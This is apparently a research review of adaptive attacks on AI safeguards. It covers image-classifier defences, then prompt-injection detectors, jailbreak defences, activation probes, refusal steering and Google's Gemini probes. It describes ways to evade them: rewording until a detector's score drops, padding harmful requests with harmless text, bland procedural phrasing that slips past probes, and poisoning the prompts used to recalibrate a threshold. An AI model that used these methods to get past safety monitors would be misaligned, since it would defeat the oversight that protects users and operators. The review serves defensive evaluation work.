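Rescaling a classifier's scores can hide the gradient too. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit of *z* = 5, and the attacker wants to lower it. With a temperature of *T*, the size of the gradient is

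*(1 − σ(z/T)) / T*.

At *T* = 1 this is 0.0067, which is enough to guide a search. At *T* = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which a computer may round to zero. Every decision at a threshold of 0.5 is the same at both temperatures, but a naive attack would succeed at *T* = 1 and stall at *T* = 0.1.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in text classifiers, which looked more robust when they were extremely miscalibrated, whether deliberately or accidentally. An attacker could undo this apparent gain by rescaling the scores before searching for adversarial inputs, so the paper recommends including this step in robustness tests.

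Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attack that ignores the gradient works better than one that uses it. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat defences that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't serve as a conclusive test.

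### Thirteen defences after the standard had risen

Athalye and colleagues also said a proper test requires an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and is restricted only by limits stated in advance. The share of new defences tested against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences published at leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. With full knowledge of each defence, they circumvented all thirteen. The abstract suggests that every defence's developers had tried adaptive attacks, but the detailed accounts identify three papers with no explicit adaptive test. In the other cases, the developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier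 defence or made the attack too complicated to work.

One of the thirteen defences, a detector, resembles a calibrated refusal threshold. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change too much. The developers set its thresholds to produce a chosen rate of false alarms on ordinary images, and they reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The final version of this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

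The attack didn't change ordinary images, so the false-alarm rate on them stayed the same. A conformal bound on wrongful refusals could likewise hold even if all of an attacker's harmful prompts got through.

The detector did worse with ten sources of noise than with one, catching 10% of altered images instead of 17% against an early form of the attack. Each extra check could raise its own false alarms, so every threshold had to be more lenient to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) similarly reports that combinations of several detectors were not much harder to defeat than the individual detectors.

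One defence, which used a set of adversarially trained detectors, remained partly effective. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its two versions had robust accuracies of 11% and 37%, compared with the 30% and 55% their developers had measured.

### Defences that adapt to each image

The closest precedent for correcting a language model at run time is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022). It examines nine defences that do extra computation on each image, against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence. Seven alter the image before it reaches the classifier (input purification), and the other two change the classifier's parameters or activations for that image (model adaptation).

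Some of the defences make a single adjustment, and others make up to 40. Seven use an additional network, three use randomness, and one uses other images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 except where noted.

| What the defence does | Type | Earlier test | Croce and colleagues' test | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
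| Stabilises features with a differential equation | Model | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Adds corrections to activations (limit 2/255) | Model | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Alters the image to weaken wrong answers | Input | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | Input | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes answers agree across altered copies | Input | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
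| Alters the image to satisfy a jointly trained detector | Input | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Alters the image to satisfy an added detector | Input | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores the structure of natural images | Input | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | Input | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Five of the underlying classifiers were already robust. Adding a defence made four of them worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and left one unchanged. The other four initially had little or no robustness, and the defences improved them by 3.7 to 33.7 points. Even the best of these results was well below what a good adversarially trained classifier achieved without any extra computation.

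The evidence that the defences didn't help robust classifiers is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The method that weakens wrong answers lowered one classifier's score by two points but made almost no difference to two others. Croce and colleagues also had to run the method that restores natural structure on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have made it less effective.

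Many of the earlier tests were too easy because the developers had attacked the classifier alone and then passed the altered images to the defended system. A popular attack program made this worse by returning the original image whenever an attack failed, so many of the supposed attacks on robust classifiers were unaltered images. The differential-equation defence had a robust accuracy of 60.9% in a test of this kind and 52.2% after Croce and colleagues ensured that every image was altered.

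The defence that makes the classifier more confident in its first answer resembles rescaling a refusal score. It almost never changes that answer, so any apparent gain must come from disrupting the attacker's search. Croce and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that uses only the predicted category and makes up to 10,000 queries. Robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

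The method that corrects activations is similar in design to Energy Landscape Steering, which also adjusts a model's hidden states by following a gradient at run time. The activation-correction method's developers reported 50% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the original test. The developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradient of the whole procedure was too hard to calculate. An attack using a rough approximation of the gradient reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger search reduced it to 5.6%.

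### Why a good detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. A detector that is robust to changes of size *ε* can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size *ε*/2.

Suppose a detector accepts an ordinary photograph of a dog and labels it correctly. If someone changes the photograph by up to 8 units, the detector either rejects it or still labels it "dog". Now an attacker changes the photograph by 4 units. The new classifier works as follows:

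1. It runs the detector and uses the label if the detector accepts the image.
2. Otherwise, it searches every image within 4 units of the altered one until it finds an image that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the detector's label for that image.

The search must succeed because the original photograph is within range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, so an accepted image must have the label "dog".

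However, the second step is far too slow to carry out with a real neural network. Tramèr argues that the result would still be surprising, because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. Someone who reports a very robust detector therefore also implies a breakthrough in classification.

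Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. The noise-based detector with the calibrated thresholds was one of the two that passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

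### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made classifiers more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Accuracy stayed the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The attack also worked on a network designed to abstain when it is unsure.

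Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks on calibration, which lower confidence, raise it, randomise it, or make calibration as bad as possible. They tested the attacks on two types of image network, using general photographs and traffic signs, with and without access to the network's internals. A small number of queries was enough to distort confidence severely.

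The worst-case attack gives wrong answers a confidence of 1 and correct answers the lowest confidence that still leaves them on top, which is about 1/*K* with *K* categories. If the accuracy is *q*, expected calibration error can reach

*(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K*.

For a two-category classifier with 90% accuracy, that is 0.55.

Recalibration didn't reliably repair the damage. Obadinma and colleagues tried a wide range of recalibration methods and adversarial defences, including two of their own, and found that significant limitations remained. For example, the worst-case attack makes a classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Temperature scaling can't undo this in a two-category classifier because it keeps the top answers in the same order of confidence. An operator who knew about the attack could reverse the order, but that would ruin the confidence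 scores for everyone who wasn't attacking.

These attacks matter for refusals whenever the threshold isn't 0.5. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.75 on the raw scores separated requests at 0.90 from those at 0.60. If an attacker lowers a harmful request's score from 0.90 to 0.70, the guard model still classifies it as harmful, but the system answers it.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) offers a partial remedy by giving a mathematical limit on how bad the Brier score can become under attack and an approximate limit on calibration error. It also introduces a form of adversarial training that can improve these limits, but this requires retraining the classifier.

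### Defences that held up

Most of the added defences failed, but adversarial training held up. At each training step, the developer searches for the most damaging change to the image within the allowed limit and trains the classifier to answer correctly despite it. Athalye and colleagues tested nine methods, two of which used adversarial training, and couldn't reduce the reported robust accuracy of either of those two.

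The protection weakens as the permitted change grows. Tramèr gives figures for a leading CIFAR-10 classifier of the time:

| Largest change to a colour value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 79% |
| 10/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 44% |

Adversarial training against one kind of change to an image also gives only limited protection against others. Because it changes the model's weights, its success doesn't show that a correction added after training can work.

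Certified methods prove that no change within the limit can alter the answer. Their accuracy figures are lower, but a stronger attack can't reduce them. One certified classifier that Tramèr cites had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

Randomised smoothing is a certified method that an operator can add to an existing classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability *p* above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

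*σ z(p)*

can alter it, where *z* is the same conversion as in signal detection theory. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.64 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 3 units out of 255 for each value.

Unlike a conformal bound, this guarantee doesn't require new images to resemble old ones. It applies to each image separately, apart from a small chance of error in estimating *p*. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer could be wrong. The classifier must also work on noisy images, which usually means training it on them first.

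### From images to prompts

The testing standard applies directly to refusals. Attackers should know about the correction and target the whole system, and researchers should compare the result with the uncorrected model under an equally strong attack. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. ProbGuard's jailbreak test did not include a comparable figure.

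The guarantees don't carry over to text so easily, because text has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Tramèr's proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps can't take you farther than their combined length. Counting changed letters meets that condition, so the proof could apply to misspellings. But a small limit on changed letters excludes complete rewordings, and robust conformal prediction has the same problem with prompts.

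People can also write jailbreaks themselves, for example by inventing a cover story for a harmful request, without needing a gradient or a similar prompt to start from. Attacking an image classifier usually requires a program to find the right pattern of tiny changes, and hiding the gradient at least slows that program down.

In other ways, attacking a language model is harder than attacking an image classifier. Most of the image attackers had the classifier's weights, while a user of a hosted language model normally sees only its replies. Almost any wrong label counted as a success against a classifier, but a jailbreak has to avoid a refusal and also produce a useful answer. The failure rates from image research therefore can't be applied to refusals, and equivalent rates can only come from adaptive tests on language models.

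## What happens when attackers adapt to a language model's safeguards?

Few tests of refusal corrections meet the standard image researchers settled on, where the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Most use published jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC*, a November 2026 evaluation of jailbreak detectors, still uses only published prompts and leaves adaptive attacks out of scope. Where researchers have run adaptive tests, the results are usually much worse.

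### Twelve published defences

The broadest adaptive test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

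The paper defines three levels of attacker access. At the highest, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. At the middle, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final output.

All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, see how well it works, keep the best attempts and build on them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

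- Gradient search, which they used on only one defence because they consider it unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets five tries per session with feedback after each, and training then updates its weights. They ran 32 sessions for each goal.
- Evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries.
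- A public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept that defence's original benchmark, so the rates in the table are not a ranking of the defences. "Injections" in the table are prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email.

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Automated attack success |
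|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Injections | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Injections | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | Injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Injections | 90% |
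| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Injections | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Injections | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Injections | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | Injections | 95% |

The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the search still succeeded 76% of the time.

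Collectively, the contest participants beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program succeeded on 69% of those. That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them were trying and the program had one run per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the program.

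### Detectors with a threshold

Of these defences, the four separate detectors most resemble a refusal threshold. Each classifies text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. The search program received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, so it could measure whether a rewording had brought the score closer to the threshold.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on the AgentDojo benchmark, in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The last column counts only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

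| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive search bypassed it in 71% of scenarios. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the fixed attack's success, so the fixed test alone would have given an operator reason to doubt them.

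PIGuard was relatively strong, but it left the agent able to complete only 39% of its ordinary tasks. At a setting lenient enough for daily use, attacks would probably succeed more than 71% of the time.

The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of detector. The adaptive attacks had a 75% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no detector, which was lower than their rate against Gemini with three of the four detectors. Adding PIGuard reduced the rate against GPT-5 Mini to 49%.

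### From prompt injections to refusals

None of the twelve defences recalibrates a model's refusals, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks. Any conclusion about refusal thresholds is therefore an inference, with these steps:

1. A refusal threshold and an injection detector both compare a score with a cut-off, so an attacker can get past either one by finding text that scores on the permitted side.
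2. Attackers can find such text. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors couldn't flag them without raising many more false alarms.
3. Rescaling a score keeps requests in the same order, so it can't separate attacks from harmless text that scores the same.

It's less certain that attackers can do this with jailbreaks. With an injection, an attacker may try to get an agent to do something harmless in itself, like sending a short email, which is wrong only because the user never asked for it. A jailbreak has to obtain harmful content, so a refusal system has more to detect in the request and the reply.

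The 98% and 100% success rates against RPO and Circuit Breakers show that adaptive attackers can obtain harmful content from defended models. But neither defence compares a harmfulness score with an adjustable threshold. The twelve results are a good reason to expect that recalibration alone won't stop an adaptive attacker, but an operator can't use them to predict the attacker's success rate.

### Probing the probes

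Tests on activation probes are more closely related to refusal calibration. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) attacked a probe that uses Llama 3.3 70B's activations to flag high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm or a good answer could bring large benefits. The probe used a threshold of 0.5 and had an average AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets.

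The attacker was GPT-5, which had no access to the probe's internals. It wrote conversations in batches, and after each batch it learned which ones had fooled the probe and, briefly, why. A separate judge model decided whether each conversation really was high-stakes.

GPT-5 tried to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, and its success rate rose from 8.0% in the first batch to 63.6% in the second half of the run. When it tried to trigger false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%. One pattern in the missed conversations was a bland, procedural tone, as in a routine note about programming hospital drug pumps. A second probe, on Qwen3 8B, raised false alarms when frightening legal language surrounded a 99-cent purchase.

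Changing the threshold can't repair this damage, because every high-stakes conversation the probe missed scored lower than every low-stakes conversation it flagged.

The result depends heavily on the attacker. Llama 3.3 70B raised its success rate at getting high-stakes conversations past the probe from 12% to 42%, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed at about 4%. An operator who had tested the probe only against GPT-OSS-120B would have thought it was robust.

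The exact rates are less reliable. The judge was another version of GPT-5, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels, so some "successes" may be the judge's mistakes. The probe also detects high-stakes conversations rather than harmful requests. Their closest test to refusals used conversations about illegal activity. GPT-5 got 40% of its high-stakes conversations past the Qwen3 8B probe, and 51% of its low-stakes ones triggered false alarms. Each figure comes from a single run.

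### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a jailbreak defence that computes a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score from a model's activations. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. One version then blocks the prompt, and another steers the model's activations towards a refusal. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) retested the defence with full access to both it and the model. For each of 100 harmful requests, a program ran up to 600 search steps to find added text that would make the attack work. The first version of the attack was designed only to weaken the model's refusal, and JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. The second was designed to lower JBShield's scores directly, and the third to do both. The combined attack lowered the toxic score below its threshold but left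 the jailbreak score high. JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are present, so lowering the toxic score was enough to evade it.

They report success rates of up to 53.4% against the blocking version and 30.7% against the steering version. These percentages exclude the 12 requests for which the search found no candidate text. Of all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on about 47 and 27, respectively. The best attack on the detector's scores alone also succeeded on about 47, so most of the successes came from getting under one threshold.

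Derya and Sunar also recalibrated JBShield, in one of the most direct tests of whether recalibration helps against an attacker. They refitted its directions and thresholds using 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, then reran the attack on each version. It succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 requests, with no sign that more examples helped. However, they didn't add prompts from the new attack to the calibration data, which an operator who had discovered the attack would do first.

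Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV flags a prompt if those numbers are unusual for both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. Plainly harmful prompts pass the check, so the model itself has to refuse them. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

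RTV caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had written to defeat JBShield, but only 133 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This was a fixed test, because those prompts weren't designed to get past RTV. When Derya and Sunar adapted the attack to RTV, it succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 515 search steps instead of 40. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening the refusal moves the 15 numbers away from their values for harmless prompts.

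This is an improvement on JBShield, but it's too early to call RTV robust. The same two people designed the defence and the attack, and Carlini and Wagner's work on image detectors shows how much a better search objective can change the result. An attacker could also use a different method, such as PAIR, an older attack that produces fluent text. RTV caught only 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. All the tests used one model.

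### Steering behind a trigger

Some defences steer a model towards refusal only when a probe's score exceeds a threshold, so that harmless requests go through unchanged. An attacker can try to overcome the steering or to keep the probe's score below the threshold.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, separated these possibilities on Mistral 7B. They tested two versions of their defence, one in which the probe decides when to steer and one in which the steering is always on. They ran a gradient attack three times on 100 harmful requests, first against the plain model and then against the model with the steering permanently installed.

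The ordinary attack succeeded 17.7% of the time with no defence and 3.7% of the time with triggered steering. The adapted attack succeeded 15.3% of the time against triggered steering, eliminating most of the protection, but only 2.3% of the time against steering that was always on. Steering still worked when applied, but the adapted text had lowered the probe's scores, so the triggered system applied it in fewer layers.

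Leaving the steering always on isn't practical, because the model then refused 69% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 11% when the probe decided whether to steer. Using a threshold avoided many of these refusals, but it also gave the attacker a way around the defence.

The success rates depend on the judge. Llama Guard gave the adapted attack a success rate of 42% with no defence and 44% with triggered steering in a single run, but Bosco and Srinivasan trust it less here because a compliant opening can skew its ratings. The outcome also varies by model. On Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture, the probe fired on all 100 prompts from an adapted attack, and only 1% succeeded. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked just as well there, so the defence's strength came from the probe.

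Always-on steering can do much less harm to a model's ordinary performance if it doesn't touch the user's request. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applies steering only to text that an agent's tools return, along a direction that makes the model less likely to treat that text as instructions. An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B without the defence and 17.5% with it. On Qwen3 30B, the rate fell from 73% to 18.8%. Both models still completed about 94% of the ordinary tasks they could do before. These results are encouraging for defending against injections, but they don't transfer directly to refusals, where the harmful text is the user's own request.

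An attacker might instead supply the steering vector. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes vectors that seem to change only a model's style but also weaken its refusals. One defense rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction exceeds a limit. In a test on a Llama model with a limit of 0.10, an attacker who knew about the limit achieved only 3% of an unrestricted attacker's increase in attack success. The threshold held against this adaptive attack, but the test covered only one combination of model and style.

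### When recalibration helps

A new threshold can stop an attack that lowers the scores of harmful prompts but leaves them above those of harmless ones. Bosco and Srinivasan found this when attackers padded harmful requests with harmless sentences, which lowered the probe's average score across the prompt. With eight added sentences, the probe flagged only 6% of the harmful prompts at its old threshold, and 90% of the attacks succeeded.

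But harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones. On the logit scale, the padding lowered the average harmful score from 7.9 to −3.8, while harmless prompts averaged −23.7. A new threshold of about −18, set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, caught every harmful prompt tested, even with 256 added sentences.

The remedy is likely to cause false alarms on long messages. With enough padding, the score settles near zero, which is the average score of the padding. A long harmless message made of similar sentences might therefore also exceed −18, so the operator would have to check false alarms on long messages separately. The researchers also note that an attacker could look for padding with much lower scores. They propose a different average that gives the most weight to the most harmful-looking words, which changes the score instead of the threshold.

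Conformal calibration gives no such protection if the attacker changes the ranking. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests a system that pools four language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The system answers by itself if its conformal set contains one option, and otherwise asks a person. Its threshold came from answers given without an attack. When an attacker put pressure on questions just above the threshold, the conformal sets contained the right answer 42.6 percentage points less often than the 90% target. With a 95% target, the shortfall was 21.3 points.

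Attackers can also target recalibration itself. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows why operators need to recalibrate. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. AUROC barely changed in any of the 18 cases, but in the worst one the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%. Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

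An attacker who can add prompts to that stored set could raise the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is set so that ten prompts reach it. If the attacker plants ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the ten, and the threshold rises to their level. In the experiment, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Genuine users would see fewer false alarms, so complaints would not reveal the attack, but testing the new threshold on a few dozen known harmful prompts would.

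Only someone who supplies the stored prompts or can edit them can carry out this attack, so it's a smaller worry than jailbreaks from ordinary users. But small calibration sets are especially vulnerable. *RISA*'s upper threshold sits just above the third-highest of 75 harmless scores, so an attacker who replaced three of those prompts could control the threshold.

### Fifty attempts at 5%

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

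*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of an attacker's goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts at each goal, the attacker has succeeded on only about half of them.

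In two recent tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an attacker tries to make a language model that reviews security alerts close real ones, and sees only the model's verdict. Over 27 alerts, 22% of first attempts worked, and the attacker got 56% of the alerts closed within eight attempts. Independent attempts at the first-attempt rate would have closed 86%. In Russinovich's test of injections that change a detail of a legitimate action, attempts succeeded 30% of the time on average. With 24 independent attempts per case, the attack would be expected to succeed in all 18 cases, but it failed in five.

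Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can use a failed attempt to work out what to change. GPT-5's rise from 8.0% to 63.6% against the activation probe would be very unlikely if its later attempts had been no better than its first ones. The provider can learn too, and may close the attacker's account or add the failed prompts to its calibration data.

A service also faces all its attackers at once. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have an 86% chance. Once one person finds a working jailbreak, others can copy it.

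### How large a budget is fair?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power. An operator could object that this overstates the practical risk, since few people will spend hours trying to get past a chatbot and a provider can limit how many requests they send. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* adds that repeated probing can itself alert the defender. A real user also wouldn't normally see a detector's confidence score.

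These tests are meant to show whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, if breaking it needs more computing power than anyone has, but they don't accept one that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs.

The objection is also weaker than it seems for most of these defences, because the attacks needed few queries. For each combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries. Hiding the confidence score would slow the search, but people in the contest produced 123 successful injections against detectors in the strictest setting without seeing the score. Only one of the four detectors, Model Armor, is proprietary, so attackers could get around request limits by practising on their own copies of the other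 three as often as they liked.

The objection is stronger when a defence makes attacks much slower. A casual user might give up if a jailbreak takes 13 times as long, which helps the provider even if a determined attacker carries on.

Whether a defence looks sound can also depend on the attacker's budget. In Russinovich's tests, where the attacker had six rounds, PIGuard kept attack success near zero on the Slack and travel tasks. With up to 800 queries, Nasr and colleagues reached 71% attack success against the same detector on Slack, travel and office tasks. The two sets of tests also used different models and search programs, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

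Reporting the success rate at several budgets would help settle both questions. An operator could look up the rate for the number of attempts its service allows, and a researcher could see whether the rate was still rising when the test stopped. Most of Derya and Sunar's searches against RTV were still running at the 600-step limit, so the 7% success rate they measured may be higher at 6,000 steps.

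## What helps in deployed systems?

Google and Anthropic both protect public models with scores and thresholds, a kind of safeguard that adaptive attackers have often defeated. Both companies have published papers describing what they built around those thresholds, and Anthropic has also published the results of attempts to break its system.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, while it processes a prompt, but don't check its reply. Cyber misuse is a hard test because harmful and legitimate requests look alike, as they did in Schwarz's matched pairs.

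The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations. They set each threshold on a separate validation set of short prompts, weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The test data differed from both. For example, the ordinary short test prompts were all about coding, a topic absent from the ordinary validation prompts. Four of the nine test sets had no counterpart in the validation data or the usual training data: long harmless prompts, long attacks, published jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten.

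Long prompts caused the worst failures. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the attacks were short harmful requests placed in similar material. A simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of these attacks, compared with 13.7% of short attacks.

Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score 6 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. With 150 other tokens, the average is

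*(50 × 6 − 150 × 1) / 200 = 0.75*,

so the probe flags the prompt. If the same request sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it. The highest token score is 6 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum would catch both.

But a maximum also gives long harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets an abnormally high score, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so a single abnormal token usually matters less.

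The table shows error rates in per cent. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify the prompt.

| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
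| Attention-trained probe, maximum score | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The maximum caught nearly everything, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. Some of these false alarms may occur because the threshold came from short prompts, and a maximum tends to rise with length. A separate threshold for long prompts might remove some of them, but the paper doesn't report how well the scores rank prompts of similar length.

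Training on long prompts cut missed long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The ten-token average did nearly as well without any long training data. Neither change solved the problem of detecting conversations that gradually turn malicious, even though the training data included such conversations.

Testing a probe on a fixed set of jailbreaks can make it look more robust than it is. The ten-token probe missed 8.6% of plain attacks but only 2.4% of the same attacks with published jailbreaks applied, perhaps because the jailbreaks' odd wording made them easier to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, the miss rate rose to 42.5%. Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini rewrote each prompt only once, without feedback from the probe. They had also tried a program that revised its attacks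 over several rounds, but it did not do significantly better.

The paper on Google's Gemini probes acknowledges that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and it cites work by Nasr and colleagues as evidence of how hard that is. Google used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use.

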